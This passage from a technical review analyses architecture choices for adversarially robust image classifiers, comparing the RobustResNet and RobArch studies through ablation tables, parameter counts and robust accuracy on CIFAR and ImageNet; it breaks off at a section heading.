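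Peng and colleagues came closer to testing pre-activation in *RobArch*, but they deleted an activation instead of moving it. Removing the last ReLU from every block of ResNet-50 reduced its ImageNet accuracy under ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255 from 30.43% to 27.05%. Removing the first ReLU made almost no difference (30.34%). Without the last ReLU, the final 1×1 convolution of one block feeds into the first 1×1 convolution of the next with no nonlinear step between them. Pre-activation keeps a ReLU between those convolutions, so the 3.4-point loss is weak evidence about pre-activation itself.

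### Basic, bottleneck or inverted bottleneck

Huang, Lu and colleagues compared the basic, bottleneck and inverted bottleneck blocks, all in pre-activation order. They found that the basic block was best in small networks and the bottleneck in large ones. The inverted bottleneck did not outperform the other two at any size, and they dropped it.

Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness in inverted bottlenecks on ImageNet. They varied the bottleneck multiplier, the number of channels in the 3×3 convolution divided by the number at the ends of the block. (*RobArch* prints this ratio upside down, but its listed settings fit only this reading.) ResNet-50 has a multiplier of 0.25, and any value above 1 gives an inverted bottleneck. For each value, they adjusted the channels to keep the network at about 26 million parameters. They trained with Fast-AT at a perturbation limit of 5/255 and tested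 at 4/255. The channel counts for the 3×3 convolutions in the table follow from the published settings.

| Multiplier | Channels at the ends of blocks, by stage | Channels in 3×3 convolutions, by stage | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 320-672-1456-3136 | 40-84-182-392 | 53.47% | 30.11% |
| 0.25 (ResNet-50) | 256-512-1024-2048 | 64-128-256-512 | 56.09% | 30.43% |
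| 0.5 | 128-256-568-1304 | 64-128-284-652 | 55.31% | 30.52% |
| 1 | 64-144-320-720 | 64-144-320-720 | 53.07% | 29.54% |
| 2 | 32-72-168-384 | 64-144-336-768 | 51.17% | 27.32% |
| 4 | 16-32-88-200 | 64-128-352-800 | 47.67% | 25.30% |

The drop at multipliers of 2 and 4 is far too large to be noise. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 three times with Fast-AT and evaluated each trained model three times, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. The difference between multipliers of 0.25 and 0.5 is small enough to be noise.

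However, the inverted networks are mainly worse classifiers, not specifically more vulnerable to attack. At every multiplier, between 53% and 56% of the images that the network classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack. The table suggests that the networks classify worse because the path between blocks becomes much narrower as the multiplier rises from 0.25, while the 3×3 convolutions become only slightly wider. At a multiplier of 4, the first stage passes on only 16 channels, and the classifier has to separate 1,000 classes using 200 features.

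The position of the inverted blocks also matters. A multiplier of 4 in the first two stages and 0.25 in the last two gave 30.79% accuracy, slightly above ResNet-50. Using 0.25 in the first two stages and 2 in the last two gave only 28.52%. The best setting in the sweep, 0.5 in the first two stages and 0.25 in the last two, reached 31.26%.

These results concern inverted bottlenecks with ordinary 3×3 convolutions, in which every output channel depends on every input channel. Widening the middle of such a block adds many parameters, so the ends have to be narrower to keep the total fixed. Many inverted bottlenecks instead use a separate filter for each channel, which takes far fewer parameters, and ConvNeXt, an ImageNet network of that kind, later did well under multi-step training. Peng and colleagues found that three of their networks ranked in the same order under Fast-AT and Standard-AT,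 but all three had a multiplier of 0.25. The ImageNet result for inverted bottlenecks is therefore based only on Fast-AT.

### Splitting the 3×3 convolution

Huang, Lu and colleagues next tried two ways of dividing the 3×3 convolution inside the bottleneck. Both come from networks for ordinary image classification.

An aggregated convolution divides the input channels into equal groups, applies a separate 3×3 convolution to each group in parallel, and concatenates the results. With four groups, each output channel depends on a quarter of the input channels, so the layer needs a quarter of the weights. The 1×1 convolution that follows mixes the groups.

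A hierarchical convolution works as a chain. It also divides the channels into equal parts, called scales, but each part receives the result of the part before it. In Res2Net, the network that introduced the design, the first part passes through unchanged and the second goes through a 3×3 convolution. From the third part on, the layer adds the previous result to the input before convolving it. If x₁ to x₈ are the parts, K₂ to K₈ the convolutions and y₁ to y₈ the results, then

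$$y_1 = x_1,\qquad y_2 = K_2(x_2),\qquad y_i = K_i(x_i + y_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i = 3,\dots,8$$

The layer then concatenates y₁ to y₈. Information from the second part can pass through seven 3×3 convolutions before reaching y₈, while the first part passes through none. One layer therefore combines receptive fields from 1×1 to 15×15.

The researchers chose four convolution groups and eight scales after testing a range of values on their smallest network. They report that each method improved the bottleneck across a wide range of sizes, and that the resulting blocks also outperformed the basic block. But using aggregated convolutions in the basic block reduced robustness.

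The large window probably does not fully explain why the hierarchical convolution helps. In a separate experiment, Huang, Lu and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 kernels across the network's stages, and larger kernels did not reliably improve robustness. Larger kernels began to help noticeably only when the group enlarged the images to 128×128 pixels, and networks trained on enlarged images were less robust overall.

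Both kinds of split save weights, which the network can spend on width. Suppose that a bottleneck has 4b channels at its ends and b in the middle. Its three convolutions then have 4b², 9b² and 4b² weights, or 17b² in total. Splitting the middle layer into four groups reduces the total to 10.25b², which leaves room for a middle of about 1.5b channels at the original size. With eight scales, and four groups within each of the seven convolutions, the 3×3 part becomes so cheap that the middle can have 2b channels:

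$$\underbrace{8b^2}_{1\times1} + \underbrace{7\cdot\frac{9}{4}\left(\frac{2b}{8}\right)^2}_{3\times3\ \text{parts}} + \underbrace{8b^2}_{1\times1} \approx 17b^2$$

About 94% of the weights are now in the two 1×1 convolutions, compared with 47% in an ordinary bottleneck.

Peng and colleagues tested aggregated convolutions on ImageNet, again widening the network to keep the number of parameters fixed. Two groups raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.43% to 32.09%. Accuracy was 31.52% with four groups, 30.07% with eight, 31.03% with sixteen, and 30.45% with one group per channel. It rises and falls irregularly beyond four groups, which suggests that differences of up to one percentage point between settings may not be reliable, but a small number of groups still seems to help on ImageNet.

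### How much does each change add?

Huang, Lu and colleagues then added the changes one at a time to their largest network. The last change was squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that rescales each channel using averages over the whole feature map. They put a shortcut around the module because the usual version reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation at each step, and every network in it uses pre-activation.

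| Block | Parameters | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, CW-40 | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 million | 56.78 ± 0.13 | 54.52 ± 0.13 | 29.76 ± 0.14 | 27.24 ± 0.15 |
| Bottleneck | 265 million | 57.49 ± 0.21 | 55.07 ± 0.10 | 32.08 ± 0.26 | 28.61 ± 0.17 |
| + aggregated convolution | 265 million | 57.50 ± 0.28 | 55.53 ± 0.26 | 31.63 ± 0.36 | 28.80 ± 0.18 |
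| + hierarchical convolution | 262 million | 59.48 ± 0.12 | 56.94 ± 0.27 | 33.46 ± 0.22 | 29.65 ± 0.14 |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270 million | 60.48 ± 0.00 | 57.78 ± 0.09 | 33.88 ± 0.03 | 29.91 ± 0.15 |

The complete block is 3.70 points more robust than the basic block under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, and 4.12 points on CIFAR-100. Under CW-40, the gains are smaller: 3.26 and 2.67 points. All five networks use between 38.8 and 39.4 billion operations, so neither parameters nor computation can account for the difference. Clean accuracy is also higher, by one point on CIFAR-10 and more than three on CIFAR-100.

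Based on the combined standard deviations of neighbouring rows, single runs of the two networks would typically differ by at most 0.45 points by chance, and averages by less. The hierarchical convolution clearly exceeds this in all four columns, with gains of 1.98, 1.41, 1.83 and 0.85 points. So does the bottleneck, with gains of 0.71, 0.55, 2.32 and 1.37. The aggregated convolution has no clear effect. Under PGD-20 it adds 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 and loses 0.45 on CIFAR-100, and its gains under CW-40 are small. The standard deviations are rough estimates, since each probably comes from only three runs, as in the group's main comparison. The standard deviation of 0.00 in the last row is surely a coincidence.

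The largest single step therefore depends on the dataset. It is the bottleneck on CIFAR-100 and the hierarchical convolution on CIFAR-10, where the convolution adds almost three times as much as the bottleneck under PGD-20. Width may also affect the result of the hierarchical step. The parameter count hardly changed, so the middle of the block probably grew from about 1.5b to 2b channels when the group introduced the chain.

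Training settings make the total gain more uncertain than random variation does. Weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every update, was 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the group's baseline recipe. Pang and colleagues found that raising it to 5 × 10⁻⁴ improved the accuracy of WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES from 50.94% to 53.83% under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under ten-step PGD differed by 7.15 points between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the gain from the complete block. Huang, Lu and colleagues used the same weight decay for every block, so their comparison is fair in that respect. But that value was poor for the basic block, and the gap could shrink or grow if each block were trained with its best value.

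### The order in which the gains appear

Each gain in a cumulative table depends on the changes that came before it. The hierarchical convolution adds 1.98 points to a bottleneck that already has an aggregated convolution, but it could add more or less to a plain one. The bottleneck's gain of 0.71 points also depends on network size, since the basic block was better in the smallest networks.

The group also tested one module, residual squeeze-and-excitation, on its own, and the results give mixed evidence about order. Adding it directly to the plain bottleneck with the same settings improved accuracy by 0.28 points under PGD-20, compared with 1.00 in the table, but by 0.98 points under CW-40, compared with 0.84 in the table.

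Architecture changes interacted much more strongly in the *RobArch* experiments. Compared with ResNet-50, the best mixed bottleneck multipliers gained 0.83 points, two convolution groups gained 1.66, and slower growth in width from stage to stage gained 1.61. If these gains were independent, they would have added up to 4.10 points, but the combined network gained only 0.61, less than any of the three changes alone. It was slightly smaller, at 24.4 million parameters, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

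The gains from the block and the scaling rule also overlap. Huang, Lu and colleagues estimate that the new block alone raises a wide residual network's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3 points, and that RobustScaling, their compound rule for depth and width, alone raises it by about 2.5. Together they add a little over 3.5 points. The block therefore adds about 3 points to the original network but only about 1 to a network that already follows the scaling rule. Because either change can provide part of the gain, neither figure is the block's true contribution.

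### RobustResBlock and the models A1 to A4

The final design, RobustResBlock, is a pre-activation bottleneck with a hierarchical convolution in the middle, whose parts are each aggregated convolutions. The group kept ReLU, which outperformed smoother activations in most tests under the baseline recipe. It also kept batch normalisation, which ranked best across datasets and attacks in a comparison with group, layer and instance normalisation. Group normalisation was slightly better on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 (55.82% vs. 55.36%). Instance normalisation, which normalises each image separately, reduced AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 16.25% to 8.18%.

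A block from the first stage of the smallest model, A1, shows how the parts fit together. Its input has 320 channels.

1. After normalisation and ReLU, a 1×1 convolution reduces the 320 channels to 160.
2. After another normalisation and ReLU, the block divides the 160 channels into eight parts of 20. Seven of them go through the chain of 3×3 convolutions, each of which has four groups of five channels.
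3. After a third normalisation and ReLU, a 1×1 convolution expands the 160 channels to 320.
4. The squeeze-and-excitation module rescales the channels, and the block adds its original input to the result.

Without the last module, the block has about 108,700 convolution weights, by a hand count that assumes the Res2Net arrangement. A basic block with the same widening factor has 80 channels throughout and 115,200 weights. The new block passes four times as many channels to the next block with slightly fewer weights. However, the seven convolutions in its chain have to run one after another, so it may take longer to run than a basic block with the same number of operations.

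Models A1 to A4 combine this block with RobustScaling, and each has roughly twice the computing budget of the one before. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with the baseline TRADES recipe.

| Model | Blocks per stage | Channels in the middle of blocks | Channels at the ends of blocks | Parameters | FLOPs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 14-14-7 | 160-448-384 | 320-896-768 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 54.42% |
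| A2 | 17-17-8 | 224-576-512 | 448-1152-1024 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 55.49% |
| A3 | 22-22-11 | 256-704-640 | 512-1408-1280 | 75.9 million | 19.9 billion | 55.84% |
| A4 | 27-28-13 | 320-896-768 | 640-1792-1536 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 56.29% |

The published specification lists 80 channels for A1's first-stage 3×3 convolution. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the 1×1 convolution before it has 160 and the two widths match in all other stages and models. A hand count with 160 channels also gives the reported total of 19.2 million parameters.

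A4 needs almost eight times as much computation as A1 and is 1.87 points more robust. More than half of that improvement comes from the first doubling, from A1 to A2.

Comparing A4 with the last network in the cumulative table shows what RobustScaling adds to the new block. Both networks use that block and need 39.3 billion operations, but the last network in the table has uniform depth and widening factor across its stages. It scored 60.48% under PGD-20 and 57.78% under CW-40 on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.26% and 57.90% for A4. On CIFAR-100, A4 was ahead by 0.37 points under PGD-20 and 0.13 points under CW-40. At this size, RobustScaling reduces the number of parameters from 270 million to 147 million but makes almost no difference to robust accuracy.

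## What did each step from ResNet-50 to RobArch add?

Peng and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into the smallest RobArch model in six steps, which together raised its robust accuracy on ImageNet from 30.43% to 39.88%. Two of the steps, moving blocks between stages and replacing ReLU with a smoother activation, added almost three percentage points each.

The group first changed one component of ResNet-50 at a time, then combined the changes that had helped, keeping each one only if it raised accuracy further. This took over 150 networks, most with about 26 million parameters. The group trained them all using Fast-AT with a perturbation limit of 5/255, which it chose by testing ResNet-50 alone. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below are for ten-step PGD at 4/255 on the full validation set. ResNet-50 reached only 25.34% when trained at 2.5/255 and 26.95% at 7.5/255, so the training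 limit changed its accuracy more than any of the six steps did.

### The roadmap

| Network after each step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain (pp) | Robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.09% | 30.43% | – | 54% |
| Stage depths of 5-8-13-1 | 57.35% | 33.33% | +2.90 | 58% |
| Two convolution groups, wider channels | 57.98% | 33.94% | +0.61 | 59% |
| Wider stem, later downsampling | 57.82% | 34.86% | +0.92 | 60% |
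| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.57% | 36.61% | +1.75 | 60% |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.04% | 39.48% | +2.87 | 64% |
| First normalisation layer removed | 62.27% | 39.88% | +0.40 | 64% |

The last column gives the approximate share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. Squeeze-and-excitation hardly changed this share, so its gain came from better classification in general. The new depths, the new stem and SiLU all raised it, so they also made correct predictions harder to overturn.

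The first step moves blocks from the last stage to the earlier ones. The second splits each 3×3 convolution into two groups and uses the saved weights to widen the channels. The gain from the second step is less certain than the gain from the first, because accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 fell slightly, from 15.46% to 15.27%. The group also tried growing the channels by a factor of 1.5 per stage instead of 2, which had helped ResNet-50 but lowered the deeper network's accuracy by half a point.

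### Downsampling later

ResNet-50's stem ends with a max-pooling layer that halves the resolution. RobArch removes this layer and halves the resolution in the first block of stage 1 instead, so that block's first 1×1 convolution runs on a 112×112 map rather than a 56×56 one. On its own, this change raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 2.65 points to 33.08% without adding parameters. By a hand count, it adds about 1% to the computation if the block's 3×3 convolution does the halving.

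Removing the pooling layer without moving the downsampling elsewhere gave nearly the same accuracy, 32.86%. But it doubles the height and width of every later feature map, so the four stages need about four times as much computation.

Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.63 points to ResNet-50 with about 0.01 million more parameters, and narrowing it to 32 channels removed 0.70 points. The effect of kernel size is harder to judge. A 5×5 kernel in the stem gave 59.59% clean accuracy but 0.09% robust accuracy, a clear case of catastrophic overfitting, and a 3×3 kernel failed in the same way. Both failures are due to a weakness of Fast-AT, and the same stems might work well with multi-step training. A 9×9 kernel raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points but slightly lowered clean accuracy, so RobArch kept the 7×7 kernel.

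Image classifiers called vision transformers usually begin by cutting the image into separate patches. A convolutional network can do the same with a "patchify" stem, for example a 4×4 convolution that moves four pixels at a time. In their second study, *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues reduced this stride so that neighbouring patches overlapped. Robust accuracy rose from 31.68% at a stride of 4 to 32.41% at 3, 32.83% at 2 and 33.20% at 1. They credit the overlap and the gentler downsampling, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because each smaller stride both increases the overlap and gives the next layer a finer map.

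The patchify stem also beat ResNet-50's original stem, which averaged 30.59% over repeated runs. The case for a convolutional stem therefore depends on combining it with later downsampling.

### Squeeze-and-excitation, SiLU and one fewer normalisation

A squeeze-and-excitation module uses two small fully connected layers to turn the channel averages into a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel. Peng and colleagues placed the module after the 3×3 convolution, where the block has a quarter as many channels as at its ends, and narrowed all four stages to offset the modules' size. By a hand count, the modules in the final network hold about 2.6 million weights, but this step added only 0.3 million parameters overall, so the narrowing removed about 2.3 million. Robust accuracy still rose by 1.75 points.

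This result conflicts with the finding of Huang, Lu and colleagues that a plain squeeze-and-excitation module reduces robustness on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues suggest that the reduction ratio explains the difference. This ratio is the factor by which the module narrows its hidden layer. Huang's group had tested only a ratio of 16, whereas RobArch uses 4. To check, they trained a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with six ratios:

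| Reduction ratio | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| No module | 48.38% |
| 2 | 49.14% |
| 4 | 49.13% |
| 8 | 49.11% |
| 16 | 48.89% |
| 32 | 48.20% |
| 64 | 47.44% |

High ratios hurt accuracy, but the module still raised it by half a point at a ratio of 16, so the ratio alone doesn't explain why Huang's group saw accuracy fall. They also used a different block and the TRADES loss, and either could matter.

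The ratio also means something different on ImageNet. The module adds 2.17 million parameters to ResNet-50, which matches only if the hidden layer has a quarter as many channels as the block's input. In most blocks, that equals the number of channels in the 3×3 convolution, so the module hardly squeezes the channels.

SiLU multiplies each value by a smooth switch between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

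SiLU is close to ReLU for large positive or negative values, but it bends gradually around zero, where ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. Both PGD and the weight updates follow gradients, and earlier work had linked smoother activations to better gradient updates and higher robustness. SiLU has no parameters, so the network didn't have to be narrowed to stay the same size. On plain ResNet-50 it gave 34.07% robust accuracy, the largest gain from any single change at about 26 million parameters. GELU, another smooth function, gave 33.12%.

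Versions with learnable parameters showed no clear improvement over plain SiLU. The best of them, a parametric SiLU, reached 33.76%, too close to plain SiLU's 34.07% to rank the two, and it was ahead at a limit of 8/255 (15.40% vs. 14.68%). Plain SiLU's simplicity is a better reason to prefer it than these accuracies.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found ReLU more robust than smooth activations on CIFAR-10 under their baseline recipe. Peng and colleagues point out in the supplement to *Robust Principles* that smooth activations helped in that study only when weight decay excluded the learned scales and offsets of batch normalisation. They regard this exclusion as the correct implementation. The benefit of SiLU therefore depends partly on whether weight decay applies to these parameters.

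For the last step, Peng and colleagues removed the normalisation after the first 1×1 convolution in each block. On plain ResNet-50, this gained 1.18 points. Removing the second normalisation gained 0.91, removing the third lost 0.84, and removing any two lost between 0.30 and 0.71. The researchers give no mechanism for this pattern. In the roadmap, the step added only 0.40 points. Two single runs could easily differ by that much by chance, since repeated runs of nearly the same network had a standard deviation of 0.27.

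### Gains that overlap

Most changes added less in the roadmap than they had added to plain ResNet-50. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues repeated all but the last step, merging the first two into one. They trained each network three times, so the gains they report for each step are more reliable.

| Change | Gain on plain ResNet-50 (pp) | Gain in the roadmap (pp) | Gain in the repeated roadmap (pp) |
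|---|---|---|---|
| Stage depths | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.28, with the next row |
| Two convolution groups | 1.66 | 0.61 | – |
| Wider stem | 1.63 | 0.92, with the next row | 1.03, with the next row |
| Later downsampling | 2.65 | – | – |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 2.21 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| SiLU | 3.64 | 2.87 | 3.22 |
| First normalisation removed | 1.18 | 0.40 | Not tested |
| Total | 15.87 | 9.45 | 9.06 |

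The separate gains add up to 15.87 points, but the combined network gained only 9.45. The stem's gain shrank the most, from 4.28 points when the group tested its two changes separately to less than one point when it used them together in the deeper network. Part of the shortfall for squeeze-and-excitation may come from the narrower stages, since the group kept the number of parameters roughly fixed as it built the combined network. In the ResNet-50 test, it added the module without removing anything.

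Combining changes could also make results worse, as it had with the three best width settings. For example, replacing ReLU with SiLU inside the squeeze-and-excitation module gave a 0.99-point gain on ResNet-50, where the rest of the block used ReLU. Once the rest of the block used SiLU, the same swap lowered robust accuracy by 1.24 points, from 39.48% to 38.24%, and clean accuracy by 1.72 points.

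The repeated roadmap confirms the sizes of the main steps, but it makes the changes in the same order as the first one. Stage depths came first, so their measured gain includes any gain they share with later changes. SiLU came near the end and still added about three points, so its gain is the least likely to overlap with those of the other steps. Nobody has reported the roadmap in a different order.

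### Changes that hurt

ConvNeXt improved its clean accuracy by using only one activation per block. But Peng and colleagues found that removing activations lowered robust accuracy in adversarial training, from 30.43% with all three ReLUs in each block to an average of 29.00% with two and 24.84% with one.

These averages don't show that the last ReLU in a block matters far more than the first. Keeping only the last ReLU gave 28.15% accuracy, compared with 27.05% for keeping only the other two and 22.24% for keeping only the first. The group's guideline that fewer activations "severely hurts" robustness is therefore too broad, though no removal helped.

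Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation gave far worse results, with 8.54% robust and 17.15% clean accuracy. The group reports that training barely converged, so the network was a poor classifier even without attacks. It also had about 50,000 fewer parameters than the batch-normalised version, close to the number of learned scales and offsets in the blocks. It probably lacked them, which may have contributed to the failure.

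Dilation spreads the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel over 5×5 or 7×7 positions, leaving gaps between them. It lowered robust accuracy to 28.38% and 27.97%, respectively. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger receptive field helps the attacker. But clean accuracy also fell, by three to four points, and about 54% of correctly classified images were still classified correctly under attack, the same share as for ResNet-50. Dilation seems to have made the network worse at classification in general. Full 5×5 and 7×7 kernels raised robust accuracy to 32.77% and 34.67%, but increased the number of parameters to 46 and 76 million.

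Dense connections, which feed each block the outputs of several earlier blocks in its stage, had little effect. Using two earlier outputs gave 30.73%, three gave 29.39%, four gave 30.52% and five gave 30.07%. These results show no trend, so they are a better reason to leave dense connections out than evidence that the connections do harm.

### Scaling up to RobArch-M and RobArch-L

The small network, RobArch-S, has 26 million parameters. To design a medium network with about 46 million parameters, the group compared larger kernels, more depth and more width. Kernels of 5×5 gave 41.00%, wider channels 41.43%, and depths of 7-11-18-1 42.06%. The deepest network became RobArch-M, and the group concluded that adding depth in proportion is the most effective way to scale.

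This comparison did not isolate the effect of depth, because RobArch-M is both deeper and wider than RobArch-S, while the other model is only wider. RobArch-M has 1.4 times as many blocks as RobArch-S, but by a hand count the extra blocks alone would bring it to only about 33 million parameters. The widths the group later published show that it is also 17% to 21% wider. The other model is 32% to 36% wider than RobArch-S. The two models differed by 0.63 points, with one run of each.

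For about 104 million parameters, the group started from RobArch-M:

| Change to RobArch-M | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.40% | 42.06% |
| 7×7 kernels | 64.08% | 40.70% |
| Same depth, about 52% wider | 66.08% | 43.81% |
| Depths of 8-13-21-2 | 64.91% | 43.09% |
| Depths of 10-16-26-2 | 65.28% | 42.85% |

The wider network became RobArch-L. Adding depth had stopped helping, since both deeper networks did worse with the same number of parameters. The network with large kernels was less robust than RobArch-M, despite having more than twice as many parameters. Increasing size also brought diminishing returns. RobArch-M has 76% more parameters than RobArch-S and gained 2.18 points over it, while RobArch-L has 127% more than RobArch-M and gained 1.75.

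The group then trained all three models from scratch with Standard-AT. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, RobArch-S, M and L reached 44.14%, 46.26% and 48.94% accuracy, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50. All three scored higher than transformers of equal size from the XCiT family, which led the ImageNet leaderboard at the time.

### Three principles and the same networks

*RobArch* ends with 18 guidelines. In *Robust Principles*, presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2023, Peng and colleagues condensed them into three principles:

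1. Keep the width-depth ratio between 7.5 and 13.5.
2. Use a convolutional stem with later downsampling, not a patchify stem.
3. Put squeeze-and-excitation modules in the residual blocks and use smooth activations without learnable parameters.

Networks built this way have the prefix "Ra", for robust architecture. The rest of the name comes from the baseline, so the number in it is not the layer count. RaResNet-50 has 27 blocks of three convolutions, which makes it an 83-layer network by the usual count.

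Based on a detailed comparison, the three Ra models for ImageNet appear to be the RobArch models under new names. The channel counts below come from the published widths and a hand count.

| RobArch name | Ra name | Blocks per stage | Channels in 3×3 convolutions | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S | RaResNet-50 | 5-8-13-1 | 72-144-280-540 | 26 million | 70.17% | 44.14% |
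| RobArch-M | RaResNet-101 | 7-11-18-1 | 84-168-332-656 | 46 million | 71.88% | 46.26% |
| RobArch-L | RaWRN-101-2 | 7-11-18-1 | 128-256-504-1008 | 104 million | 73.44% | 48.94% |

Within each pair, the clean accuracy, the AutoAttack accuracy and three accuracies under 100-step PGD are identical to two decimal places. New training runs would almost certainly have changed some of these 15 figures. The Fast-AT results are also identical for the two larger pairs. For the smallest pair, the Fast-AT robust accuracies differ slightly (39.88% and 39.65%) because the second is an average over repeated runs, apparently of the network that still had its first normalisation layer.

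The architectures also match once their widths are expressed in the same way. Peng and colleagues list widths of 64-128-252-504 for RaWRN-101-2. RobArch-L has 512-1024-2016-4032 channels at the ends of its blocks and a quarter as many in the middle, split into two groups of 64-128-252-504 channels each. With the listed widths taken as channels per group for all three Ra models, a hand count gives 26.14, 45.90 and 104.07 million parameters, exactly the totals for RobArch-S, M and L. If the widths were the full channel counts and there were no groups, RaResNet-50 would have only about 9 million parameters.

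The published files are consistent with this. The account AnthonyPeng uploaded RobArch-M to the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a file of 368,007,641 bytes, and Peng and colleagues list RaResNet-101 at 368 MB. Files of the same size can hold different weights, and Peng and colleagues cite *RobArch* in their code repository's README without stating that the models are the same. But the matching accuracies make another explanation unlikely.

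The three principles leave out the ImageNet models' use of two convolution groups and the removal of their first normalisation layer, a change that added little or nothing. The groups also affect how the first principle's width-depth ratio is calculated. Peng and colleagues give the three models ratios of 9.0, 7.6 and 11.6, all inside the recommended range. These ratios count the channels in only one group, whereas ResNet-50's ratio of 32 counts every channel in the 3×3 convolution. Counting every channel gives the three models ratios of 18.0, 15.2 and 23.2. They are proportionally deeper and narrower than ResNet-50, but all three lie outside the range, so their accuracy can't confirm its upper limit.

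Many of the single-change experiments also appear in both studies with the same accuracies, including those on stem width, later downsampling, squeeze-and-excitation and activation functions. The new ImageNet evidence in *Robust Principles* is the repeated roadmap, the overlapping patches and the random sample of depths and widths.

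## How much of the gain remains when size and computation are matched?

Two networks of the "same capacity" may have the same number of parameters or the same FLOPs. RobustResNets match the FLOPs of plain wide residual networks but have about half the parameters. RobArch matches the parameter count of ResNet-50 but uses more FLOPs. An advantage is more convincing if it holds under both comparisons.

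### Equal computation on CIFAR-10

Huang, Lu and colleagues paired each RobustResNet with a plain wide network with similar FLOPs. They trained each network three times with the baseline TRADES recipe, and the accuracies below are averages under AutoAttack.

| FLOPs, plain and new | Plain network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | RobustResNet | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Gain on CIFAR-10 (pp) | Gain on CIFAR-100 (pp) |
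|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 and 5.1 billion | WRN-28-10 (36.5 million parameters) | 51.66% | A1 (19.2 million) | 54.42% | 2.76 | 1.49 |
| 9.6 and 10.8 billion | WRN-34-12 (66.5 million) | 51.97% | A2 (39.0 million) | 55.49% | 3.52 | 2.21 |
| 18.6 and 19.9 billion | WRN-46-14 (128 million) | 52.63% | A3 (75.9 million) | 55.84% | 3.21 | 2.20 |
| 38.8 and 39.4 billion | WRN-70-16 (267 million) | 52.80% | A4 (147 million) | 56.29% | 3.49 | 2.88 |

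The standard deviations of the plain networks were at most 0.29 points on CIFAR-10, so chance can't explain these gains. Size can't explain them either. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the parameters by 7.3 and the computation by 7.5, but adds only 1.14 points. A1 has a fourteenth of WRN-70-16's parameters and uses about an eighth of its computation, yet is 1.62 points more robust. On CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 did slightly worse than WRN-46-14, while A4 still gained half a point over A3.

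The gain is larger when parameters are matched instead of FLOPs. A2 has about as many parameters as WRN-28-10 and is 3.83 points more robust. At the next two sizes, A3 is 3.87 points more robust than WRN-34-12, and A4 is 3.66 points more robust than WRN-46-14. But each RobustResNet in these pairs uses about twice as many FLOPs as the WRN. Matching FLOPs is therefore the stricter test for this family, and the gain under that test is about three points.

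Networks with equal FLOPs can still take different amounts of time to train. Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34-5 in 20 hours on one V100 GPU and WRN-34-10 in 32 hours. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the FLOPs, but training took only 1.6 times as long, probably because wide layers use the GPU more efficiently. Deep, narrow networks use it less efficiently. By a hand count, A1's blocks contain 315 convolutions that must run one after another, compared with 24 in WRN-28-10, so A1 may take considerably longer to train.

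The gain also depends on the training loss. At about five billion FLOPs, A1 beat WRN-28-10 under PGD-20 by 5.18 points with ordinary adversarial training, 2.84 with TRADES and 1.65 with MART. Accuracy varied more across the three losses for WRN-28-10 (52.44% to 57.69%) than for A1 (57.62% to 59.34%), so a better loss and a better architecture seem to provide some of the same improvement.

### Networks from automated search

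Neural architecture search uses an algorithm to choose how the layers connect inside a small unit, or cell, that the network repeats. Huang, Lu and colleagues included three designs found this way in their comparison at about five billion FLOPs. One, AdvRush, came from a search that favoured cells whose loss changes smoothly with the input.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
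|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% | 26.75% |

Among the searched networks, only AdvRush clearly beat the plain network on CIFAR-10, and its advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100. RobNet was worse than the plain network on both datasets. A1 beat the best searched network by 1.52 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.10 on CIFAR-100. An appendix to the same study gives the lead over searched networks as at least 2.5 points, which is inconsistent with these results.

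The comparison somewhat favours A1. The AdvRush and RACL searches optimised only the cell, not the network's depth or width. Huang, Lu and colleagues then changed the number and width of these cells to reach the target FLOPs, whereas they had chosen A1's block, depth and width using the same TRADES recipe as in the comparison. The results show that the complete A1 design is better than these scaled-up cells, but not that careful ablation always finds better blocks than automated search.

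### Why matching parameters flatters WRN-34-R

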